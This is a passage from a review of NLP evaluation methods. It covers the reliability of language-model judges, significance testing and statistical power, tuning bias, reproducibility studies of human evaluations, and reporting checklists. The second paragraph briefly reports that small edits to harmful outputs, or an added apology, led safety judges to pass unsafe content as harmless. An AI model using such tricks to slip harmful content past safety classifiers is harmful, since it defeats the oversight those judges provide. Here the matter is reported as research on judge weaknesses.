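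Their main objection is that researchers usually validate a judge only by its correlation with human ratings, often without giving the judge and the human raters the same task. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries together and scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Three later papers compared LLM judges with those ratings. One used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, which included spelling and word choice. Another used the original definition but described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The third gave no definition and asked the judge either to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. If a judge disagrees with the human ratings under these conditions, the cause may be the model or the different task.

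Language models used as judges also depart from the criteria they are given. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which models confused fluency with relevance, preferred longer answers, or favoured an answer because of its position. In other work, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify as many as 100% as harmless, and adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could have a similar effect. Judges' written explanations usually sound plausible, but the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed hadn't tested whether those explanations reflected how the model reached its verdict.

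Checking that a judge's verdicts are consistent is also not enough, because a consistent judge can miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four domains, using edits that changed only a text's style, which a judge should ignore, and small edits to something the judge was supposed to assess. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for changing them after relevant ones. They often detected when a claim became broader but missed when it became more certain, as when "the drug may reduce pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".

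Even a very capable judge can measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working together in which the judge was meant to find false claims but flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts. An agent that wrote "my teammate says the bridge opened in 1950, which is wrong" could be marked as hallucinating for correctly reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges had the same problem when scored in the same way. The problem affected some conditions more than others, so it biased the comparison between them.

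Using language models as judges on a large scale creates a further problem when the judge is related to the models it evaluates or to those that generated their training data. Models tend to score answers from their own family more highly. Chehbouni and colleagues also point to "preference leakage", in which a system trained on data from a relative of the judge gains an unfair advantage. A judge from an unrelated family reduces this risk. Using several judges also helps, but only if they make different mistakes, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the correlation between judges' errors in its audit.

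Chehbouni and colleagues accept that language model judges are generally cheaper than people. They object that researchers count only the immediate price and ignore energy use and the loss of work for annotators. These objections are relevant to whether a judge is worth using, but not directly to whether its scores are accurate.

### Why poor human ratings can't validate a judge

Readers can't tell how good a language model judge is from its correlation with human ratings unless they also know how well human raters agree with each other. Suppose a paper reports only that its judge correlates at 0.6 with human ratings of coherence. The judge is doing as well as another group of raters if two such groups would also correlate at 0.6, but much worse if they would correlate at 0.9.

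Inconsistent human ratings limit how closely any judge can correlate with them. If two independent groups of raters correlate at 0.5, then under the usual assumptions even a judge that measured coherence perfectly would correlate with either group at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging over more raters raises this limit. Noise in the ratings can also inflate the correlation, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which very uncertain human labels had this effect.

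Adding more raters won't help if they all make the same mistake. If raters received no definition of coherence and tended to reward longer summaries, a language model judge biased towards length would agree with them closely, although neither would be measuring coherence. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, where people and models may agree because they share a bias. Readers can look for such a bias only if a paper gives the rating instructions, describes the raters and releases the ratings.

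When researchers use human ratings to validate a language model as a judge, they need to document those ratings better than usual, because every later use of the judge depends on them. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious sign that papers using human ratings this way reported them any better than other papers did.

A sound check of a language model judge uses texts from the same task as the main evaluation, including some difficult ones. The researcher asks people and the model the same question about each text, then measures, for each criterion, how well the model agrees with people and how well people agree with each other. The researcher also includes pairs of original and edited texts, some with an irrelevant change and some with an important one, to test whether the model responds only to the important changes. If the researcher used any of these texts to improve the prompt, the final check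 needs new ones.

### What to report about a judge

*LLJ Cards* turns recommendations from several fields into 45 questions, covering the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, trial runs, the final set-up, and the checks on the results. Many of them help with planning, such as who might be harmed by a wrong score. To repeat or assess the judging itself, a reader needs at least these details:

- The exact model version, the date of access and the sampling settings. "GPT-4" or "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because companies update and withdraw models.
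- The full prompt, with the definition of the criterion, any examples or references, and the required form of the answer.
- What the judge saw at one time. If it compared two texts, the report should also give their order. A judge that always chose the first text would give a system a 100% win rate if its outputs always came first, and about 50% if the order were random.
- The calculation of the score. Suppose a judge assigns a 30% probability to the answer "1" and 20% to "2". One team may record a win for the first text, while another rescales the probabilities and records 0.6 to 0.4.
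- The treatment of ties, refusals and answers that the software couldn't read. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers at random, but another team might drop them and get a different result.
- The other models and prompts that the team tried, and how it chose among them. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that favours its own system has not run a fair test.
- Any family relationship between the judge and the systems it evaluated.
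- The evidence of validity for each criterion, with the human instructions, the number of raters and items, and the agreement between people.

Even with these details, no one can repeat an evaluation after a company retires the model used as the judge. Releasing the judge's individual verdicts lets others check the calculations, and releasing the judged texts lets them try a new judge. Bavaresco and colleagues found that large open-weight models performed nearly as well as GPT-4o, so researchers who prefer a commercial judge can often add a second set of scores from an open-weight model that others can run later.

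## Deciding whether one system is better

Suppose system A answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and system B answers 82%. B did better on these questions, but people usually want to know whether it would also do better on other questions of the same kind. Chance could explain the gap in at least two ways. Another 1,000 questions might have suited A better, and the same systems might give different answers on a second run.

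### Two points on 1,000 questions

A system's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. This variation is called sampling error, and the standard error measures its typical size. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.26 percentage points for A and 1.21 for B. If the two systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.21²), or about 1.75 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it would run from −1.4 to 5.4 points. This range includes zero, so B's lead could easily be luck.

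But A and B answered the *same* questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired analysis uses this by looking at the difference on each question. If B alone is right on b questions and A alone on a, the standard error of the difference is √(a + b − (b − a)²/n)/n. Here are two sets of results that both give scores of 80% and 82%:

| Both right | Only B right | Only A right | Both wrong | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
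|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 710 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. These p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both systems were right or both were wrong. The first result is borderline. An exact version of the test gives 0.057, the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The second result is weak evidence for B, and the averages alone would not distinguish it from the first.

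Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, found that NLP researchers who treated two systems' results on the same test set as independent often understated the significance of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions, because it usually gives a more precise estimate without requiring more data.

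The questions may also depend on one another. If a benchmark asks 16 questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the 16 questions provide less information than 16 unrelated ones would. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test, the correction raised a real model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

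Miller's invented comparison of two models shows how much these details matter. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon wins by 2.5 on 5,000 mathematics problems. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant after accounting for pairing and clustering, even though Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks and by larger margins.

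### Variation between runs

Evaluators can reduce the noise from a language model's random sampling by asking each question several times and averaging the results for that question before they calculate the standard error. Counting four answers to one question as four questions would make the result look too precise. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

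Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing it for this purpose. On a true/false test, a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at the normal temperature will always answer it correctly at temperature zero, and one that is right 40% of the time will always be wrong. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance due to the choice of questions. In another, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, though the model itself is unchanged.

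Training also involves randomness, so two copies of a model can score differently because they started from different random values or saw the data in a different order. A test based on one copy of each system can't show that the better one's training method would win again. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a translation researcher's blog post, therefore recommends several training runs, and ideally human evaluation, with significance tests as a fallback when neither is feasible. This is good advice for comparing training methods. Someone choosing between two finished commercial models only needs to know how those models perform, so the uncertainty over questions and answers matters more.

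### Choosing a test

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) bases the choice of test mainly on how the metric behaves. McNemar's test suits answers scored as right or wrong. If the score is an average over many items, a paired t-test is often suitable because such averages tend to be normally distributed, as the test assumes.

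BLEU and F1 are not averages of item scores, so researchers usually use one of two methods that make no assumption about the curve:

- In a randomisation test, a program swaps the two systems' outputs on a random selection of sentences and recalculates the difference in BLEU. It does this thousands of times. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation.
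- In a paired bootstrap, the program draws a new test set from the old one, with some sentences appearing twice and others not at all, and scores both systems on it. It repeats this many times to see how much the difference varies.

Dror and colleagues' decision tree recommends these methods when the dataset is "small". They evidently mean small enough for the computation to be practical, because elsewhere they count a bootstrap on a small test set as a mistake. When the test set has few sentences, the resampled sets may not resemble the wider range of texts the researcher cares about.

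The bootstrap also explains the odd result from Marie and colleagues in which one ruined sentence lowered a system's score by 6.8 BLEU points, yet the difference was not significant. More than a third of the resampled test sets leave that sentence out, and in those the two outputs tie, so the test correctly finds no evidence of a general difference.

### Tests too small to find a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer one to the other. If researchers ask 100 people, they have a more than 80% chance of getting a significant result, and 80% is the usual minimum for adequate power. If they ask 25, the chance is about 30%.

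A small study can also exaggerate the difference between two systems. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer the better system for the result to be significant, so every significant result in its favour will overstate the true figure of 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

For a power analysis of right/wrong answers, with one answer per question, Miller's formula for the number of questions comes to roughly

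n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of questions on which the systems disagree) / (difference)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. If A and B really differ by 2 points and disagree on 10% of questions, the evaluator needs about 1,950 questions. If they disagree on 20%, the number is about 3,900. With 1,000 questions, even the first comparison has only about a 50% chance of a significant result.

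Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, having calculated that 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The calculation contains an arithmetic error, and the stated assumptions give about 730. But those assumptions include knowing each model's exact probability of answering correctly. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question, the same example needs about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 is too few for many current tests. On a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest difference that the evaluator can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

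Card and colleagues estimated this smallest detectable difference for the tasks in GLUE, against the best system of May 2020, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record:

| Dataset | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
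| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The first three datasets were too small to reliably detect the gains researchers were claiming on them. Most of the papers reported no significance test, but Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant. They assumed that the systems disagreed roughly as often as systems with similar scores had in the past.

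For translation, they estimated that a test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, though they based this on four comparisons in one language pair. Human evaluations often had less power. The most common design at EMNLP 2019 had three people rate each of 100 items. With the disagreement typical of most of the rating data they examined, this design has adequate power only if the systems differ by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

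### Which system had more tuning

A statistically significant difference between two systems can still come from unequal effort in tuning them. Researchers usually train a model with many combinations of settings and keep the best result. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. As with prompts, a team that tries more combinations for its own model than for the older one gives its own model an advantage.

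In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found that which system does better can depend on the number of trials. They compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network on film reviews. Logistic regression was expected to do better with fewer than ten trials each, and the neural network with more. After 50 trials, the neural network's best score was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. In another comparison, of three ways of representing words, each was the best choice for some amount of computing time, from under two hours to ten days.

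Their remedy is to report the expected score of the best model after one trial, two trials and so on. Researchers can estimate this from trials they have already run. Suppose three trials scored 70, 75 and 80. The expected score after one trial is their average, 75. For two trials, Dodge and colleagues' method gives 77.2. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased and tends to be too low, though this does not weaken the case for reporting expected scores. The estimate is too low in this example because the calculation allows the same trial to count twice. The three possible pairs of different trials have best scores of 75, 80 and 80, which average 78.3.

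If the system with more tuning wins, the reader can't tell whether its better score comes from the method or the extra tuning. This problem doesn't arise when the system with less tuning wins, because tuning it further would not overturn the result. Giving both systems the same number of trials doesn't guarantee fairness, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers may already know good settings for a familiar model.

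Few papers give readers enough information to judge whether one system is better. Dodge and colleagues found that, of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

### What researchers do in practice

The survey covering the longest period is by Marie and colleagues, who examined 769 translation papers from the main ACL conferences. They recorded whether each paper had tested differences in metric scores for statistical significance. The share that had done so peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts the share at under 30% in the survey's most recent years. Most authors relied only on the size of the difference.

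Other weaknesses grew at the same time:

- In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% of papers used BLEU as their only evidence, up from 74.3% over the whole period. Researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of these never appeared in a later translation paper at these conferences.
- Almost no papers before 2015 compared their scores with ones copied from earlier papers, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. Copying a BLEU score also makes a significance test impossible, because the test needs the older system's translations.
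- In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better although the systems they compared had used different data or prepared it differently. Marie and colleagues consider this a minimum, since they left out doubtful cases.

In those two years, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, and compared systems with different data. Marie and colleagues also scored every paper, giving one point each for using more than BLEU, testing significance, having comparable scores and using identical data. The average total fell over the decade.

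The survey probably understates the problems in some respects, because a paper counted as testing significance if it did so for just one comparison. But some authors may have run a test without mentioning it.

A later survey gives no sign of a recovery in significance testing. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) examined 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 and found BLEU in 98.8% of them, the same share that Marie and colleagues had found. At least 40 of the papers (12%) used a bootstrap test. The earlier survey counted every kind of test, so this figure isn't evidence of a further fall.

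Human evaluation may have become more common. According to *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*, fewer than 10% of the papers in the older survey used it to confirm gains. *Pearmut* (2026) found some human evaluation in 26 of 108 recent translation papers (24%). That count includes small studies, and *Pearmut* judged that another 55 papers needed human evaluation but lacked it. Yang and colleagues found that NLG papers on translation were about half as likely as other NLG papers to include human evaluation.

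Outside translation, Dror and colleagues found that 63 of 180 experimental papers at ACL 2017 tested significance. Of these, 21 didn't name the test, and 6 of the other 42 used an unsuitable one. In the journal TACL, 18 of 33 papers tested significance, and none of those that named the test used an unsuitable one.

| Papers | What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2017 | Any significance test | 35% | Dror and colleagues |
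| TACL 2017 | Any significance test | 55% | Dror and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2018 | Average and spread of scores | 10% | Dodge and colleagues |
| ACL 2017–2021 | Any significance test | 25% | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| ACL 2017–2021 | Error bars or similar | 10% | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| Translation, 2020–2023 | Bootstrap test | at least 12% | Cavalin and colleagues |
| Human evaluations, 2024–2025 | Standard error or similar | 10% | Mei and colleagues |

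The surveys looked for different things, so the table doesn't establish a trend. The most recent figure also covers only human evaluation, and practice in automatic benchmark tests may differ.

Researchers who run many significance tests rarely correct for the number of tests. If a researcher compares two equally good systems on 20 independent datasets, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 0.05 threshold is 64%. Dror and colleagues found that 110 of the ACL papers used several datasets, but only three made a correction. All three used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025.

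### Whether significance tests are worth the trouble

A post titled *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022) criticises the habit of adding significance tests to fix every weakness in an experiment. The criticism is partly justified. In the first case above, two versions of McNemar's test give p-values of 0.046 and 0.057, which are too close to justify reporting a discovery for one and nothing for the other. On a test set as large as QQP, a gain of 0.2 points may also be statistically significant but make no practical difference to users. *NLPStatTest* (2020) therefore combines significance tests with measures of effect size and power.

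A significance test also does not make the metric valid. In Marie and colleagues' Japanese–English comparison, the system that human judges ranked lower had a statistically significant lead in BLEU, while the difference in chrF was not significant.

*Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater* argues that abandoning significance tests altogether would leave researchers free to explain differences that are only noise. Reporting a confidence interval avoids most of the misuse of these tests, because it shows both the size of the difference and the uncertainty. For systems A and B, "a difference of 2 points, with an interval from 0 to 4" is more useful than "significant" or "not significant".

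A large gain on a large test set is often convincing without a significance test. A rise from 80% to 90% on 1,000 independent questions is about six standard errors, even without pairing the two systems' answers. But on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 10-point gain is three problems. Even if the older system solved nothing that the new one missed, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. When both the gain and the test set are large, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should spend more effort checking for contamination, unequal tuning and differences in data, which no significance test can detect.

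The right thing to report depends on the comparison:

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Both systems answered the same items | The difference with a paired interval, the number of items and groups of related items, and how often each system alone was right |
| The older accuracy score comes from another paper | An unpaired interval, with a note that it is less precise and that the settings may differ |
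| The older BLEU score comes from another paper | No claim of superiority until someone has the older system's outputs |
| The claim is about a training method | The average and spread over several training runs, and the number of tuning trials for each method |
| The gain is large | The interval, and the checks for causes other than the method |
| The gain is significant but tiny | Its size, and any evidence that users would notice it |
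| The gain is not significant | The interval and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, without a claim that the systems are equal |
| There are many datasets or metrics | Every result, the number of comparisons and any correction |

Authors also need to explain what their error bars mean. According to the conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), they should state which source of variation the bars cover, such as the choice of data or random initialization, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. Over 25 training runs, for example, the standard error of the mean is only a fifth of the standard deviation.

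## Reporting an evaluation so that others can repeat it

Error bars show how much a score might vary with other test items or training runs, but not whether the scoring script has a bug or the paper omits a setting. A reproduction study can reveal both problems because a second team has to carry out every step itself, though it must first find out what the steps were.

### Rerunning published systems

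Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, collected attempts to repeat an evaluation under the same conditions as the original. They found 34 pairs of papers, each an original and a repeat, with 549 scores that were clear enough to compare:

| Result of the repeat | Scores |
|---|---|
| No score, for example because the code failed | 36 |
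| Same score | 77 |
| Better score | 178 |
| Worse score | 258 |

Of the 513 repeats that produced a score, 77 gave an identical score, which is 15.0% rather than the 14.03% stated in the review. One 2016 paper accounts for 44 of the 77 matches, and without it the share falls to 7.5%.

An exact match is a strict test, and many of the differences were tiny, but about three fifths exceeded 1% of the original score and about a quarter exceeded 5%. On a BLEU score of 30, a 5% change is 1.5 points, enough to reverse many published comparisons.

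Repeats gave worse results than the original more often than better ones, and Belz and colleagues consider the reason unclear. One plausible explanation is that authors tend to publish their best run, which an ordinary repeat is unlikely to match.

Missing details explain some of the larger gaps. When one researcher rebuilt a model from Michael Collins's 1999 parser, it made 16.7% more errors than Collins had reported. Another researcher's version of a related model made 11% more errors, but matched the original after Collins helped. In a third case, a system for recognising names stayed about 20 F1 points below the published result even with the original author's advice. Such gaps can come from settings as minor as how a system treats ties, rare words or capital letters. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites research that traced 80% of failed attempts to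 reproduce results to missing information about data.

Public code helps but isn't always enough. In one study covered by the review, a master's student tried to repeat results from ten papers whose code and data were available, with a limit of eight hours. Half of the 120 scores matched exactly, and 26 runs failed or took too long.

A result can be repeatable and still be invalid. Another team rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments, and got the same ranking with scores within 0.04 of the originals. But the competition's data contained accidental clues to the answers, and the scores fell sharply when the team ran the systems on a corrected version.

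### Trying to repeat human evaluations

In the ReproHum project, many NLP labs work together to learn what makes a human evaluation easy or hard to repeat. The original plan was to choose published experiments that differed in the number of raters, their training or expertise, and the difficulty of the task. Two labs would repeat each experiment with new raters. If the results were close enough, later rounds would also change the number of raters or the difficulty.

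Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the labs ran out of experiments:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Papers from ACL and TACL, 2018–2022, that mention "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 papers |
| The paper had a human evaluation that the labs could realistically repeat | 116 papers |
| The author replied to an email | 45 papers |
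| The author could supply enough details to continue | 20 papers, with 28 experiments |
| The labs could establish all the properties they needed | 15 papers, with 20 experiments |
| The labs chose a balanced set | 6 experiments |
| The labs had found no flaw | 1 experiment |

The labs could have repeated fewer than 5% of the 116 evaluations from public information alone. In 59 papers they couldn't tell how many people had taken part, and in 37 they couldn't tell what kind of people the participants were. Among the authors who replied, 16 could not send the system outputs or the rating interface. When authors couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had done the work at a university, usually as graduate students, and had since left, and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies withheld details for business reasons.

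The paper's main figure is that 13% of papers were suitable, which matches 15 of the 116. The other 87% were not necessarily bad studies, since some authors who never replied may have had complete records. The first cut, from 177 papers to 116, also had little to do with reporting, because it removed papers that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost over $2,000 to repeat. The figure of under 5% is more informative for someone writing a paper, because it reflects what a reader can do without help.

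The flaws came to light only when the labs examined the files behind the six chosen experiments. They included:

- mistakes in the published figures, which made systems look better or worse than they were
- a number of items that didn't match the files
- a failed attempt to randomise the order of items
- very unequal workloads for raters who had supposedly done equal amounts
- improvised attention checks, which the authors could no longer describe and had applied to only some raters
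- a choice to use one preferred rater's judgements instead of an average.

Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but someone reading only the paper could not see most of these flaws.

The labs decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two labs run the corrected version. Comparing the two new runs can show which designs give repeatable results, but it no longer tests whether the published finding was right.

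ReproHum is closely linked to ReproNLP, a shared task in which teams repeat earlier evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers the fifth edition, counting two held under the earlier name ReproGen. *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) reports that five of the six teams registered that year submitted a repeat, and that the outcomes varied. Five repeats are far too few to estimate what share of published findings would hold. Some repeats also depend on the original authors' willingness to help. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a human evaluation of a translation error detector with such help.

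### Measuring how close a repeat came

Four teams separately repeated a 2018 study of automatic essay scoring. According to the 2021 review by Belz and colleagues, all four found similarly large deviations from the original scores, but only one concluded that it had failed to reproduce the study. Without a shared measure, each team decides by its own standards whether it has reproduced a result.

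For single scores, ReproHum uses the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of several results as a percentage of their mean. It is 0 if the results are identical. The version for small samples is

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s/m × 100

where n is the number of results, m is their mean, and s is their standard deviation, itself corrected for small samples.

Suppose raters gave a system an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a repeat gave 3.8:

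1. Subtract 1 from both scores so that the scale starts at zero. This gives 3.2 and 2.8, with a mean of 3.0.
2. Calculate the standard deviation. The usual formula gives 0.283, and the correction for a sample of two raises it to 0.354.
3. Put these into the formula: 1.125 × 0.354/3.0 × 100 = 13.3%.

With only two results, the coefficient is almost exactly the difference divided by the mean (0.4/3.0). Skipping the first step would give 10.0% for the same ratings, so anyone comparing coefficients needs to know how each team treated the scale. The choice of score matters even more. If a classifier's accuracy is 98% in one study and 99% in another, the coefficient is 1.0% when calculated from accuracy but 66.5% when calculated from the error rates, 2% and 1%.

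A low coefficient also doesn't guarantee that a finding held. Here are two invented comparisons on the same five-point scale:

| | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison, system A | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.2% |
| First comparison, system B | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.2% |
| Second comparison, system A | 4.4 | 3.8 | 19.3% |
| Second comparison, system B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 22.2% |

In the first comparison, the repeat's scores are very close to the original ones, but a different system wins. In the second, the scores change much more and A still wins clearly. ReproHum's labs therefore also report the correlation between the two sets of scores, measure agreement where raters assign labels, and list which of the original conclusions the repeat confirmed. That list is the most useful of these to a reader who wants to know which system is better.

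### What checklists have changed

In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a forerunner of the ACL checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to state whether their paper included details such as the number of training runs, the metrics and a link to the code, but they could answer "no" and still submit.

Magnusson and colleagues compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten details they could compare were more common after the checklist was introduced. This is weak evidence of improvement, because it compares what authors claimed with what a reader found. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors claimed to have made code available for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. If NLP authors exaggerated to the same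 degree, the share of submissions that linked to code would be about 33%, rather than the 45.9% claimed.

Any improvement seems to have come early, since the answers barely changed from one conference to the next. But all four conferences took place within about a year, which isn't long for habits to change. About 77% of reviewers found the answers at least somewhat useful.

Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those that answered "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend would suggest. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box regardless of what they had done, and that reviewers judged the paper rather than the checklist. Submissions with and without code were accepted at nearly the same rate, so authors had little incentive to release it.

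One of their recommendations was to publish the answers so that authors would be accountable for them. EMNLP did this in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the forms for 3,214 accepted papers. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were empty or had at most ten words. The forms for 15.5% of main-track papers contained a contradiction, such as a statement that the authors had used no data or software followed by a "yes" to having documented it. (The abstract gives 6%.)

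Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that the length of an explanation is a crude measure, because ten words can be plenty. They also didn't check the "yes" answers against the papers, which is the check that someone repeating an evaluation would most want. They didn't compare the published forms with unpublished ones, so the study shows that publication didn't stop careless answers, but not whether it made authors more careful. Two of the proposed fixes are to disable questions that no longer apply, which would prevent contradictions with very little effort, and to set a minimum word count, which might only make the explanations longer without improving them.

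Authors can also use a limitations section to disclose barriers to repeating their work, but few do. *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that 181 papers (1.13%) acknowledged such a barrier, such as missing documentation, incomplete code or a commercial model that might change. ReproHum's experience suggests that a much higher share of papers have these problems, at least among those with human evaluations.

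Checklists are probably useful reminders, especially for new researchers, but a completed one is poor evidence that anyone could repeat the work. It is better to have someone verify the answers. NAACL, another NLP conference, tried this for code in 2022. Participation was voluntary, and 24.3% of papers received a badge for open-source code.

### Releasing the result for every item

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) argues for publishing item-level results. Dhar and colleagues cite it because an average can hide failures on individual examples.

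*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes making it the norm to release item-level data in a standard format. Its archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Some of this data comes from HELM.

An average score can hide problems with a test, as an analysis of one test in the archive shows. The test is meant to measure simple deduction. For example, a model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and then have to say what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, the groups mostly matched the items' answers rather than the difficulty of the deduction. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals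 they tend to name. On a few MMLU questions, models that did well on the rest of the test did no better than weaker models, or did worse, which can be a sign that a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong.

One objection to publishing test items is that it makes contamination more likely. The paper responds that developers can filter out items they know about, and that benchmark creators can restrict access or delay releasing the data. Filtering depends on the developer's honesty, so restricting access or delaying release is safer for a test still in use. Authors can also keep the questions secret and publish only the item numbers and each system's mark on each item, which is all a paired significance test needs. Others can then check whether the reported lead could be due to chance, although they can't look for bad questions.

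For human evaluations, the equivalent is a file with one row per judgement and a random number in place of each rater's name. Such a file would have revealed the unequal workloads that ReproHum found. It can also threaten raters' privacy. If the raters were three of the authors' colleagues, their ages and native languages may be enough to identify them. Authors can describe the raters as a group rather than individually, and ask them beforehand for permission to publish their judgements.

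### Shared formats for results

Even when two teams release complete results, their files can differ so much that comparing the results takes days. A shared format specifies what each file contains and where. The OpenEval format stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, and it also records the metric. With such records, anyone could have compared the prompts and scoring methods behind LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores.

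The OpenEval team has so far done much of the collecting and converting, and acknowledges that maintaining such an archive takes sustained effort from many groups. The format places few restrictions on what some fields contain, which lets it cover agents and tools, but two teams could follow it and record different amounts of detail. It is designed for benchmarks, so a human evaluation still needs a description of the raters and their instructions. HEDS covers these, and ReproNLP teams fill it in for the studies they repeat.

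Every Eval Ever is another shared format for evaluation results, and *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard way of reporting them. Having several formats is a nuisance but not a serious problem if software can convert between them, and OpenEval's team is building a converter. However, no format can recover a detail that nobody recorded, so saving the information during the evaluation matters more than which format authors choose.

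### Cost and page limits

Thorough reporting takes time that authors could spend on their next paper, but recording details during a study takes much less work than reconstructing them later. ReproHum's researchers had to send further questions about 26 of the 28 experiments, usually in several rounds, and still couldn't complete the record for eight. The original authors had to search through old files to answer.

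Page limits don't justify omitting details altogether, since conferences usually allow appendices of any length. Deadlines are a better reason, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest letting authors submit appendices, code and the checklist a week after the paper.

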